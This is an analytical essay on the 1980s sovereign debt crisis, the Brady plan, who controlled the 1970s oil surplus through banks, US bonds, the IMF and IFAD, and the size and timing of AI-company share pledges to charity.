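The first stage of the rescue, from 1982 to 1985, postponed repayments without reducing the debts, and banks charged higher interest on the postponed loans. In the larger cases, the IMF refused to approve its own loans until the banks agreed to lend more, each in proportion to its existing loans to the country. This "concerted lending" stopped individual banks from leaving the others to support the borrower.

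In 1983 banks lent $12.7 billion of new money to Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, which owed them about $17.8 billion in interest that year. The new loans covered about 70 per cent of the interest and added $12.7 billion to the debt. Later agreements, beginning with Mexico's in 1984, gave borrowers more time to repay and cut the margin over LIBOR to about 0.8 percentage points.

By 1985 smaller banks were less willing to take part, and some borrowers had lost patience. Peru's new president, Alan García, announced a limit on debt payments. In October James Baker, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that banks lend $20 billion over three years to a group of heavily indebted countries, which eventually numbered 17. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank would increase their lending by $10 billion. In return the countries would make reforms such as privatising state companies and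 opening to foreign investment.

Lenders came close to meeting these targets, according to a later study that Truman cites. But the plan added to existing debt, so it could work only if exports and output grew quickly. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, which hurt Mexico and other oil exporters, while Argentina and Brazil struggled with annual inflation above 100 per cent.

In February 1987 Brazil stopped paying interest on its longer-term bank debt. That May Citicorp, Citibank's parent company, set aside about $3 billion against losses on loans to developing countries, and the other large banks soon did the same. The eight largest banks together reported a loss of $5.5 billion for the year. Banks were also selling their loans to one another at a discount. Around 1988 the debts of eight Latin American countries sold for an average of 50 cents per dollar owed, with Argentina's at 29 cents and Chile's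 at 60.5.

### The Brady plan

In March 1989 Baker's successor, Nicholas Brady, proposed that banks accept a permanent loss in exchange for safer claims. A bank owed $100 might swap the loan for a $68 bond that paid a market rate of interest, or for a $100 bond with interest low enough to cost the borrower about the same. Banks could avoid a reduction by lending new money, but few did.

The country usually secured the new bonds by buying American government bonds that would be worth enough after 30 years to repay the new bonds' full principal. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, about $10 invested today grows to $100 in 30 years, so a country could secure $68 of principal for around $7. Loans from the IMF and the World Bank helped countries buy this security, guarantee some of the interest and buy back old debts at a discount.

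The IMF also became willing to lend to countries that were behind on their payments to banks. Until then, banks could delay a country's IMF money by refusing to settle, which gave them a strong position in negotiations.

Mexico issued the first Brady bonds in 1990, and Brazil reached its agreement only in 1994. Across 18 countries, banks gave up about $61 billion of the $191 billion they were owed, or 32 per cent.

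### What each group paid

The banks' shareholders bore most of that $61 billion. They also earned less for years, with the eight largest American banks making an average annual return of 4.2 per cent on their capital from 1983 to 1989, compared with 9 per cent for American banks generally. But none of them failed because of loans to developing countries, so these loans cost their depositors nothing. The banks had absorbed the borrowers' defaults, as an intermediary with its own capital is supposed to, and so protected the oil exporters among those depositors.

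The cost to taxpayers is harder to add up, because governments and international agencies mostly provided loans, which the borrowers were supposed to repay. Truman's figures give a rough idea of how the risk moved from the banks to other creditors. Between 1985 and 1989 the banks' claims on the 17 countries fell by $23.5 billion, while the countries' total debt rose by $44.4 billion. Other creditors, including governments and international agencies, therefore held about $68 billion more. Some of that increase involved no new lending, because the dollar's fall after 1985 raised the dollar value of debts in other currencies.

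Taxpayers also bore part of the loss. *Debt Relief* notes that some countries let banks deduct bad loans from their taxable profits. At a tax rate of 35 per cent, a bank that wrote off $100 would pay $35 less tax, provided it had enough profit. *Debt Relief by Private Creditors* lists tax relief among the incentives that persuaded banks to take part in the Brady plan. The size of the subsidy varied because many European countries let banks deduct their reserves against losses, while the United States did not.

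People in the debtor countries lost income on a much larger scale. The economies of six of Latin America's main borrowers grew by an average of 5.6 per cent a year from 1970 to 1981, then shrank by 0.4 per cent a year from 1981 to 1984, according to *External Debt and Macroeconomic Performance in Latin America and East Asia* (Sachs, 1985). By 1984 their combined output was about 16 per cent below what it would have been at the earlier growth rate. This gap overstates the loss from the crisis, because borrowing had contributed to the earlier growth. Average inflation in these countries also rose from 46 to 138 per cent a year.

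Bianchi, in *Crisis, Adjustment, and Debt in Latin America, 1981-1985*, called the crisis Latin America's deepest and longest since the Great Depression, and expected income per person in more than half of the region's economies to be lower in 1990 than in 1980. Country Studies' *To the Brink and Back, 1982-88* describes how many people in Mexico resented paying for mistakes they blamed on the government and the ruling party. Those who had moved dollars abroad before the devaluations kept them, while the public debts that had helped supply those dollars remained.

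Romanians bore the loss in an especially direct way. From about 1986 their dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, exported a growing share of the country's output, including basic foods, and used part of the proceeds to repay foreign debts early.

### Why relief took seven years

Truman, who was a senior Federal Reserve official throughout the crisis, argues in *The road to the 1980s write-downs of sovereign debt* (2022) that any change of strategy needed the agreement of the borrowing countries, the banks, the banks' home governments and the IMF.

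In 1982 none of these groups wanted to reduce the debts. Borrowers feared losing access to new loans. In December, Brazil's acting economy minister told American officials that the country expected to be borrowing normally again within a year. Officials and many economists thought the countries were only short of cash and would grow out of their debts once the world economy recovered. Voluntary lending did not resume even after the recovery came.

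The four groups changed their minds at different times. Eleven Latin American governments met in Cartagena in 1984 and failed to agree on a common plan. The IMF's views began to shift around 1987, and Japan soon proposed bonds similar to those Brady later adopted. In September 1988 Brady was still criticising the use of public money to reduce debts owed to banks. A presidential election was approaching, and the administration did not want American farmers and local governments to ask for the same treatment.

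Delay also gave the banks time to build up capital. If the eight largest banks had lost 32 per cent on all their loans to developing countries, the loss would have used up 70 per cent of their capital and reserves in 1982, but only 34 per cent in 1988. *Default and Interest Rate Shocks* (Almeida, Esquivel and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the delay to American regulators who feared a banking crisis at home. The FDIC judged the policy a success because the large banks survived, but the borrowing countries spent those years paying interest on debts that the banks would eventually reduce.

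Truman thinks relief could have come in 1986 or 1987 but doubts that it would have done much for growth in 1988 and 1989. He notes that Chile and Colombia, which had no Brady agreements, grew faster in the early 1990s than most countries that had them. But neither country is a good guide to what earlier relief could have done for Argentina or Peru. Chile had already reduced its bank debt by other means, including swapping debts for shares in companies, and banks' claims on it fell from $14.3 billion in 1985 to $9.1 billion in 1989. Colombia had avoided rescheduling its debts in the first years of the crisis.

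### Lenders, borrowers or interest rates?

Critics blame the lenders for lending too much relative to their capital, charging too little for the risk and stopping too suddenly, and the borrowers for wasting the money. Esquivel, Kehoe and Nicolini (2019), in *Lessons from the Monetary and Fiscal History of Latin America*, trace most of the region's economic instability to a lack of fiscal discipline. Mexico's budget deficit was nearly 15 per cent of GDP in 1982.

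The case for blaming interest rates is that more than forty developing countries got into trouble at about the same time. They had different governments and policies, so a cause outside all of them must have played a part. But Sachs found that the countries hit hardest by world events were not always the ones that failed. The table gives his figures for growth and for the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports.

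| Country | Yearly GDP growth, 1970–81 | Yearly GDP growth, 1981–84 | Terms of trade, 1979–83 compared with 1975–78 | Rescheduled by 1984? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7.6% | 0.8% | −29% | Yes |
| Mexico | 6.7% | −0.9% | +26% | Yes |
| Venezuela | 3.7% | −2.2% | +64% | Yes |
| Philippines | 5.9% | −0.6% | −16% | Yes |
| Thailand | 7.1% | 5.3% | −14% | No |
| Indonesia | 8.0% | 4.3% | +36% | No |
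| South Korea | 8.1% | 7.6% | −3% | No |

Mexico and Venezuela were better off on this measure than Thailand or South Korea, even after Sachs added the effect of higher interest rates. But five-year averages don't show when the gains and losses came. According to another study that Sachs cites, the countries that rescheduled their debts gained more from export prices up to 1981 and then lost more by 1983. A government that borrowed against the high prices could be in serious trouble even if its average price over the period was good.

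Almeida and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation with a model in which a government defaults when that seems better than paying. They fitted the model to Mexico and simulated interest-rate rises as large as Volcker's. Of these rises, 5 per cent led to default if lenders recovered nothing afterwards, and 12 per cent did if lenders always recovered the same share of the debt. The figure was 21 per cent if the government and the lenders bargained over the share, because lenders who can earn high interest elsewhere will settle for less to end the wait.

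The model suggests that higher interest costs alone are unlikely to explain Mexico's default, but this result depends heavily on how soon the government expected a deal. When the researchers shortened the average wait for a deal from more than five years to two, 41 per cent of the rises in interest costs led to default. The model also treats default as a choice, whereas Mexico asked for help after its lenders had refused to renew its loans and it had run out of dollars.

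### South Korea's debts

South Korea's experience suggests that heavy borrowing alone did not make the loans unpayable. In 1981 it was the world's fourth-largest debtor, owing $32.4 billion, or 49 per cent of GDP, according to *External Debt and Macroeconomic Performance in South Korea* (Collins and Park, 1989). Relative to GDP, it owed more than Brazil. South Korea's president had been assassinated in 1979, and the next year output fell by 4.8 per cent and inflation reached almost 29 per cent. Yet the country met all its debt payments, and by 1986 it was reducing its debt.

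Its exports made the difference. The table combines Collins and Park's figures for debt with Sachs and Sundberg's for exports.

| Year | Foreign debt ($ billion) | Exports ($ billion) | Debt as a share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 27.2 | 17.5 | 155% |
| 1981 | 32.4 | 21.3 | 152% |
| 1982 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 169% |
| 1983 | 40.4 | 24.4 | 165% |
| 1984 | 43.1 | 29.2 | 147% |
| 1985 | 46.8 | 30.3 | 154% |
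| 1986 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 128% |

Between 1980 and 1986 the country's debt grew by 8.6 per cent a year and its exports by 12.1 per cent, so the debt became easier to carry even as it grew. The debt-service ratio stayed close to 20 per cent.

Government policy helped to produce those exports. Foreign loans needed approval from the finance ministry, which kept good records of them and steered credit to chosen industries, especially exporters. Little of the borrowed money left through capital flight. In 1980 the government devalued the won, which made Korean goods cheaper abroad. Sachs concluded that exports and exchange rates explained the difference between East Asia and Latin America better than the amount borrowed or the size of the state. He later noted that the Philippines, which did have to reschedule, had a heavy debt relative to its exports.

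South Korea also made mistakes. Its huge investment in heavy industry in the 1970s added to inflation and slowed export growth, although some of the steel and car plants later succeeded. Workers bore part of the adjustment through lower real wages, which fell by 4.7 per cent in 1980 and another 2.6 per cent in 1981.

The evidence suggests that the rise in interest rates and the recession explain why so many countries got into trouble at once, while exports and exchange-rate policy largely explain which ones escaped. The banks increased the danger by lending so much and then shortening the terms of their loans as the risks rose. South Korea also benefited because banks kept lending to it, which its own policies could not guarantee. It added more than $22 billion to its debt from 1979 to 1982, and much of its recovery came after that. If the banks had stopped lending in 1980, as they did to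 Mexico two years later, South Korea's factories might not have had time to earn the dollars they eventually did.

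## Who controlled the oil money

According to Truman, any change in the strategy for Latin America's debts needed the agreement of the borrowers, the banks, the banks' governments and the IMF. He does not include the oil exporters, although their deposits had helped to fund the banks. The exporters still owned their money, but others decided where it went and what happened if a borrower could not repay.

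Owning the surplus, choosing who receives it, and setting the terms when repayment fails are three separate powers. An owner can easily lose the other two, since depositing money in a bank gives the depositor no contractual say over the bank's borrowers. Control rights are the legal power to choose recipients, set terms, or replace the people who do. The table shows who held each power in the main channels of the 1970s.

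| Channel | Who owned the money or a claim to it | Who chose the recipients | Who set the terms if repayment failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | Oil exporters, as creditors of the banks | Banks | Banks, joined after 1982 by the IMF and rich countries' governments |
| US government bonds | Saudi Arabia, as a creditor of the United States | Congress and the president, through the budget | The United States |
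| IMF Oil Facility | Lending governments, as creditors of the IMF | IMF, within set limits | IMF |
| OPEC Fund | The fund, using its members' contributions | OPEC members | OPEC members |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | The fund, once its members had paid | A board of donors, oil exporters and recipients | The same board |

### Bank deposits

An oil exporter could choose its bank and move its money when a deposit matured. By late 1974, King Faisal had authorised only 18 international banks to take deposits from Saudi Arabia's central bank, and adding another required the consent of the king and his ministers, according to Brookings. These controls didn't give Saudi Arabia a say over which governments the banks lent to. It could threaten to withdraw its deposits, but that would hurt a bank without redirecting any of its loans.

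Brookings puts Saudi Arabia's total surplus from 1974 to 1982 at $160 billion and says almost all of it ended up in the Eurodollar market, which is hard to reconcile with Saudi purchases of American government bonds. Adamson, reviewing David Spiro's *The Hidden Hand of American Hegemony*, reports that ordinary bank deposits made up no more than a third of OPEC's surplus. Smith gives a similar figure of 38 per cent, which includes other short-term investments.

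### Saudi purchases of US government bonds

In July 1974 William Simon, the new US Treasury secretary, and his deputy, Gerry Parsky, left on a trip that took them to Saudi Arabia (Wong 2016, *The untold story behind Saudi Arabia's 41-year secret debt*). Simon, a former bond trader, had a growing budget deficit to finance. History News Network's *Revealed* reports that the trip led to an understanding that the United States would buy Saudi oil and supply military equipment, while Saudi Arabia would put billions of dollars into US government debt.

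*The Hidden Hand of American Hegemony* (Spiro, 1999) recounts how Simon secretly agreed to let the Saudi central bank buy Treasury bonds outside the usual auctions. Under this "add-on" system, the Treasury issued bonds in addition to those it auctioned. King Faisal insisted on secrecy, and the United States also had a reason for it, because it had promised other industrial democracies not to make such arrangements on its own.

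To hide the purchases, the Treasury published holdings only for the region as a whole. In 1979 Congress's auditors found "no statistical or legal basis" for this, according to Financial Advisor, but they could not force the Treasury to release the figures. Outsiders had to estimate Saudi Arabia's holdings until May 2016, when the Treasury first disclosed them, as reported in Fortune's *We Finally Know How Much U.S. Debt Saudi Arabia Owns* (2016).

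Whether Saudi Arabia bought the bonds in return for American protection is still disputed, as Norrlof (2024) notes. Gulf News' *Bloomberg piece on US debt to Saudi Arabia overreaches* argues that simple economics explains the purchases. The secrecy and the special access show that the two governments negotiated over the purchases, but Saudi Arabia might have bought just as many bonds without the weapons, since it had to put its money somewhere and wanted to be able to get it back quickly.

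A bondholder has no vote on how a government spends the money. The United States could also create the dollars it owed, so Saudi Arabia's main risk was that those dollars would buy less by the time it spent them. Spiro explains the borrower's advantage with a model by Jan Tumlir, an economist at the body that oversaw world trade rules. In the model, one country exports oil to three others and saves in the currency of one of them. Unless the exporter later spends those savings on goods, the country that issues the currency can print money to pay for its own oil and to lend to the other two, at no real cost.

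The two countries also set up a Joint Commission on Economic Cooperation in 1974. The auditors' 1979 report described its aims as strengthening political ties, supporting Saudi industry, recycling petrodollars and spreading American technology, according to CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*. According to the newsletter yawboadu, which draws on the same report, the commission's work included highways, solar energy research, and statisticians from the University of Maryland who trained officials to run a census and measure consumer prices. Saudi Arabia was spending its own money on services for itself, so nobody had a loan to repay. Better-trained officials could also help it spend more of its income at home.

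### The IMF Oil Facility and the OPEC Fund

The IMF mostly lends money that its members have paid in as subscriptions. For the Oil Facility, which ran from 1974 to 1976, it instead borrowed from 16 members and Switzerland, then lent the money to countries with higher oil bills. Healey told Parliament that Middle Eastern oil producers had made the largest contribution to the first round (Hansard, 1974).

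The facility raised 6.9 billion Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account, according to the IMF's *Annual Report, 1977* (1977). That was about $7.9 billion at the exchange rate of June 1976. Lenders earned 7 per cent on the money for 1974 and 7¼ per cent on that for 1975. The IMF had to repay most lenders in eight half-yearly instalments, starting after three years.

A country that wanted to borrow in 1975 had to show that dearer oil had caused its payments problem and describe its plans for solving it. According to Hansard (1975), it could then borrow up to the lower of two limits:

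- 125 per cent of its IMF quota, which sets the size of its subscription
- 85 per cent of the increase in the cost of its oil imports

A country with a quota of SDR 100 million whose oil bill had risen by SDR 120 million could borrow SDR 102 million. Most borrowers paid interest close to market rates, but donors subsidised loans to 25 especially hard-hit countries, according to the IMF.

A government that lent to the facility had a claim on the IMF, not on the country that borrowed the money. When India repaid SDR 200 million early, the IMF paid the same amount back to Iran, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Votes at the IMF depend mainly on quotas, so lending to the facility gave the oil exporters little extra influence over its rules.

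According to the IMF, the share of its members that borrowed from it peaked in the 1970s because the Oil Facility was easy to use and had few conditions. But even if oil exporters had supplied all of the facility's money, it would have been only 5.5 per cent of their combined surplus for 1974–76.

OPEC's members kept more control over the money they put into their own fund, the OPEC Special Fund, later renamed the OPEC Fund for International Development. They set it up in 1976 with about $800 million, little more than 1 per cent of the oil exporters' surplus in 1974. It lent to developing countries outside OPEC on easier terms than the banks offered. Only OPEC members governed the fund, so the countries that supplied the money also chose the borrowers and could decide what to do if one failed to repay.

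### Votes in the agricultural fund

The World Food Conference of 1974 called for a new fund to help poor countries grow more food. Rich countries and oil exporters would both pay for it, and the recipients would share in running it. It became the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), which began work in November 1977.

Governments could not sign the founding agreement of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) until they had pledged $1 billion in freely convertible currencies. They pledged $1.012 billion, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the International Fund for Agricultural Development* (1977). The largest pledges were $200 million from the United States, $124.75 million from Iran and $105.5 million from Saudi Arabia. The table compares each group's pledges, including those in other currencies, with its share of the votes, which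 is taken from IFAD's *Voting Rights of Member States and Membership of the Executive Board* (2005).

| Group | Founding pledges | Share of pledges | Share of votes, 1977–97 | Share of votes, May 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich donors | $567 million | 55.5% | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Oil exporters | $436 million | 42.6% | 33.3% | 17.1% |
| Other developing countries | $19 million | 1.9% | 33.3% | 37.9% |

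Each group had 600 of the 1,800 votes, regardless of how much it paid. The donors divided 105 of their votes equally and the other 495 according to contributions. The oil exporters divided 150 equally and 450 according to contributions, while the other developing countries divided all 600 equally. If every country had joined and paid what it first pledged, the United States would have had about 180 votes, Iran 141 and Saudi Arabia 122. The United States would have supplied almost 20 per cent of the money and held 10 per cent of the votes.

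The founding agreement, reprinted in the Parliament of Australia's *International Fund for Agricultural Development Act 1977* (1977), left the choice of projects to an executive board of 18 countries, six each from the rich countries, the oil exporters and the recipients. Approving a project took three-fifths of the votes cast, or 1,080 if everyone voted. No group could reach that figure alone, but any two could. The oil exporters were in a strong position because they could side with the rich countries as fellow contributors or with the recipients as fellow developing countries.

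A group that would be outvoted could still stop a decision by staying away, because the board could not meet unless members holding at least half of each group's votes were present. In practice, IFAD reported in 2005 that it had made every decision by consensus in 28 years.

Contributors could not restrict how the fund used their money, and they could get it back only if the fund closed. Staff could not take instructions from any government, and outside institutions generally appraised the projects. The fund made a large share of its loans on very easy terms, and grants were normally limited to one-eighth of its annual commitments.

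The voting rule gave each group little reason to pay more. If Saudi Arabia had doubled its contribution, it would have gained votes only from Iran, Kuwait and the other oil exporters. If all the exporters had doubled their contributions, nobody's votes would have changed. They could also have paid much less as a group and kept their 600 votes. Recipients gained no votes by contributing.

In 1994 a committee of members recommended linking votes more closely to contributions, to give every country an incentive to pay. The members agreed in January 1995, and the new rule took effect in February 1997, ending the equal split between the groups. Of the original 1,800 votes, 790 were now shared equally among all members and the rest depended on what each had paid, according to *The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD)*. Each later round of fundraising created 100 new votes for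 every $158 million, as IFAD's *Voting Rights* explains. The other developing countries still had a guaranteed third of all votes, regardless of what they paid.

The oil exporters lost most from the change. They received less than 8 per cent of the roughly 835 votes created in the next three rounds. Part of their decline came from unpaid pledges, because only money that a country had paid counted towards its votes. If every country had paid in full, the oil exporters would have had 19.1 per cent of the votes in 2005 instead of 17.1 per cent. The rest of the decline came from the new rule and from how little they pledged. Their surpluses of the 1970s had long since gone, which probably made them less willing to give.

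The oil exporters also lost their middle position between the donors and the recipients. By 2005 they and the other developing countries together held 55 per cent of the votes, too few to reach the board's original three-fifths threshold without some of the donors. But the recipients kept far more influence than at the World Bank's fund for poor countries, where the same two groups together held about 40 per cent.

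### Did markets or Washington direct the money?

In the market account, oil exporters wanted somewhere safe to keep money they might need back soon, London banks provided it, and deficit countries wanted loans. Each acted in its own interest, and the money reached the countries that needed it without an official plan. Brookings adds that inflation had risen above American interest rates, which gave banks good reason to seek higher returns in faster-growing developing countries. Washington also had a part in this account, since the Treasury opposed an official scheme and the Ford administration urged the banks to lend.

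Spiro thinks the market account is wrong about where the money went. Much of OPEC's surplus went directly to the governments of the largest industrial economies, including the United States. Bank lending was already growing, and the oil deposits did not change its trend. Most of the new bank credit went to about half a dozen newly industrialising countries, which used it to buy goods from the five largest industrial economies. The other developing countries covered their deficits mainly with official money, such as foreign aid and IMF loans.

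Spiro concludes that American power did more than markets or international institutions to recycle petrodollars. Rich countries had agreed to share both the deficits and the oil exporters' capital, but the United States sought Saudi money for itself. American officials often just let markets work because the results suited the United States, and Spiro doesn't claim that they had a grand strategy.

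The timing supports part of this argument, because syndicated lending also grew quickly in years when little oil money was arriving. The secret bond purchases also show that Washington competed for the money. But the first destination of a Saudi dollar does not show who ultimately used it. If the US Treasury borrows $1 billion from Saudi Arabia, it can borrow $1 billion less from American investors, who can then lend that money to Brazil.

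The oil exporters' surplus had to match deficits somewhere, so Spiro's statement that "petrodollars were not recycled by any agent", which Adamson quotes, goes too far if it means that the money failed to reach countries in deficit. Spiro's stronger point is that nobody took responsibility for getting the money to the countries that needed it most.

Banks and governments were also hard to separate. Selva (2020) treats American banks as part of US foreign financial policy. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the 1974 deal is overrated, since the surplus behind it had disappeared by the late 1980s or early 1990s. That is a good reason not to credit the deal with the dollar's later strength, but it is little help in working out who controlled the money in 1974.

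### Why the official channels stayed small

Official lenders had less money than the commercial banks. At the end of 1975 the 21 largest American banks had assets of nearly $400 billion, while the IMF and the European Economic Community could lend just over $20 billion, according to Brookings. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the banks had already lent out much of their money. But a bank could raise more by taking deposits, whereas the IMF had to negotiate each increase with its members. In January 1975 a committee representing those members agreed unanimously to let the IMF borrow up to SDR 5 billion for the Oil Facility that year (Hansard, 1975). It eventually raised SDR 4.3 billion.

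Banks were also faster and suited the oil exporters better. A syndicated loan took about two months to arrange, while the agricultural fund started work three years after the conference that proposed it. Exporters got bank deposits back within months, but money lent to the Oil Facility could be tied up for seven years, and money given to the agricultural fund was not repaid.

The largest obstacle was probably political. According to Beroud's conference paper *From rivals to partners*, the IMF was looking for a new purpose after the fixed exchange rate system it oversaw collapsed in the early 1970s. It saw that it could help recycle the oil money, but this conflicted with American strategy towards OPEC and with the banks' interests. With far more Saudi money, the IMF would have competed with the US Treasury for funds and with Citibank for customers.

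The rivalry faded as the debts grew. By the late 1970s, Beroud writes, finance ministries had realised that cheap bank loans were letting countries put off dealing with their deficits, and banks had begun to worry about repayment. The banks wanted official protection, but the IMF was reluctant to provide it and even more reluctant to share its information with them.

*An Additional Public Assistant*, another conference paper, draws on the archives of the IMF and the Carter administration and on the papers of Citibank's Walter Wriston. It finds that by the end of the decade commercial bankers were among the most vocal supporters of giving the IMF more money. With more money, the IMF could lend to countries struggling to repay the banks. The banks would still choose their own borrowers, but governments would carry more of the risk of bad loans.

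## Measuring the AI windfall and finding out who controls it

The Bank of England could trace most of the oil surplus of 1974 because oil exporters had already deposited or invested it. Most of the AI money promised to the public is still in shares, and some of the owners can change their minds. The promises add up to a very large sum, but charities can spend very little of it today.

### Revenue and profit

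In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion but an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity.

Some of Anthropic's reported losses involve no cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's pre-listing filing, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that a loss of about $80 billion came from notes whose value rose with the company's stock. If a company has issued a note that converts into a million shares, and the share price rises from $50 to $80, it has to record an extra $30 million of debt, and therefore a loss, although it has paid nobody. Mowshowitz called Anthropic profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash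 than it spent in the first half of the year. Five days later, Anthropic reported the third-quarter operating loss in an amended filing.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, or $68 billion. OpenAI is not publicly listed, so it does not have to publish quarterly accounts, and there is no profit or loss figure to go with the revenue. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI's performance for the quarter was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections.

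By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion in cash. But it has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Donors are therefore relying on the value of the company's shares, which reflects what investors expect it to earn later.

### What the owners have promised

Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) compares three groups of Anthropic shares that their owners have set aside or promised for public purposes.

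The first group belongs to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026 and contributed 846.8 million shares to it, equal to 5 per cent of the company as of June. The second group comes from employees, about half of whom take part in a share-donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each given by newer staff. The third comes from the seven founders, who have pledged 80 per cent of their shares. In the filing, these pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could withdraw one without breaking a contract.

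The table values Anthropic's shares at $87.64, their closing price on 23 November 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's holding is as of the end of 2025.

| Pool | Size | Legal form | Who decides | When it can move | Paid out so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Company wholly owned by Anthropic | Not yet disclosed | No timetable | None reported |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $21 billion | Shares pledged through a company programme | Each employee | Mostly by mid-May 2027 | None reported |
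| Anthropic's match | $49 billion | Shares promised under a written plan | Employees, whose gifts trigger it | After each employee's gift | None reported |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $118 billion | Revocable statements of intent | Each founder | Partly around mid-May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | None reported |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Nonprofit holding equity and rights to shares | The foundation's board | No public market for the shares yet | $41 million in 2025, several hundred million dollars since |

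The news site TechCrunch estimated the sizes of the employees' pledges and the match. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 21 November that nobody had yet given any of the money in the first three rows.

Anthropic has separately announced cash donations, which also take time to reach their recipients. In November it pledged $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area through 2027. The first payments came to $500,000, or 1 per cent of the pledge, and went to four recipients, including a food bank and a winter shelter. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a programme that places early-career workers in nonprofits. It gave another $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. Together these sums come to $440 million, or 0.6 per cent of the value of the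 Public Benefit Fund.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), the company said the fund and the earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20 per cent of its shares to public benefit. The estimates in the table add up to about 18 per cent of pre-listing shares, so the company's figure is plausible. But the founders' pledges account for about 8 of those 18 percentage points, so the founders could still decide to keep nearly half of the promised stock.

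### How the total moves with the share price

TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. That corresponds to about 1.64 billion shares:

value in billions of dollars = 1.64 × share price

Each $1 change in the price adds or removes $1.64 billion. The next table applies the same method to each pool, in billions of dollars. The founders' figures assume that the founders keep their pledge and own about 1.35 billion of the shares it covers, the number implied by the Associated Press's valuation of $112 billion at the listing price.

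| Share price | Fund | Employees' pledges | Match | Total without founders | Founders' pledge | Total with founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95.00 | 80 | 23 | 53 | 156 | 128 | 284 |
| $87.64 | 74 | 21 | 49 | 144 | 118 | 262 |
| $83.00 | 70 | 20 | 46 | 136 | 112 | 248 |

In the four days between the first two prices, the total excluding the founders fell by $12 billion, more than Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have directed to all causes since 2014.

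The match adds another uncertainty. Anthropic would add $53 billion to the employees' $23 billion, an average of $2.30 for each dollar they give, which suggests that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-to-one rate. If an employee who qualifies for that rate keeps $1 million of shares instead of donating them, charities lose $4 million.

The fund can also grow. Anthropic's board may, but doesn't have to, add another 2 per cent of the company's shares for each 50 per cent rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, so the first increase would become possible at about $124.50 a share, which is above the first day's high. At that price the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion, and another 2 per cent of the company would add about $45 billion. It is unclear from the published terms whether the second increase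 would become possible at $166, which is double the baseline, or at about $187, which is 50 per cent above $124.50.

Existing shareholders bear the cost of Anthropic's own gifts. Suppose a company worth $100 has 95 shares and issues another five to a charity. Each existing share's claim on the company falls from $1.05 to $1. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic has already recorded a large non-cash expense for its charitable giving. Personal donations by employees and founders don't directly cost other shareholders anything.

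### When the shares can become grants

Most Anthropic employees face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end around mid-May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up can last 365 days from 18 November 2026, though it could end early, after the third-quarter results, and they can sell some shares around the 180-day mark. Many employees also cannot donate most of their shares before the spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

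Charities might not be able to sell everything at the current price when a lock-up ends. The fund, the employees' pledges and the match amount to 1.7 times the 980 million shares that Anthropic's listing put on the market, or about three times with the founders' shares included. To avoid pushing the price down, a careful seller would probably spread the sales over years.

Some of the employees' money will also pass through donor-advised funds before it reaches a working charity. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor has given the money away but recommends where and when it goes. If an employee donates $1 million of shares to one of these accounts at Daffy, a provider that works with Anthropic, the charity that runs the accounts becomes the legal owner of the shares, and the employee can generally claim a tax deduction for that year. The charity can then sell the shares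 and hold or invest the proceeds until the employee recommends a grant.

American law sets no deadline for donors to recommend grants from a donor-advised fund. A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year, but a donor-advised fund has no such minimum. If all $70 billion of the employees' pledges and the match went into these funds, donors could recommend $10 billion of grants in the first year or none at all.

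An employee who gives shares to a donor-advised fund no longer owns them but in practice usually chooses who gets the money, since the charity that runs the account tends to follow the donor's recommendations. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, still owned its bank deposits but could not choose who borrowed them.

Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, told the Associated Press that people working in AI are already giving and that this generation will give faster than earlier ones. Nash has a business interest in that giving. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, also sees reason for faster giving because AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril". But he adds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

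### Two projections of yearly giving

Estimates of how much the AI windfall will add to philanthropy are around $40 billion a year. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year of intended philanthropy. Alexander Berger projects roughly $40 billion a year, which he compares to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The Next Web notes that Berger's figure is a modelled projection and that nobody has committed the money.

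Any such projection multiplies three quantities:

giving per year = value of the stock × share that owners actually donate × share of donations paid out each year

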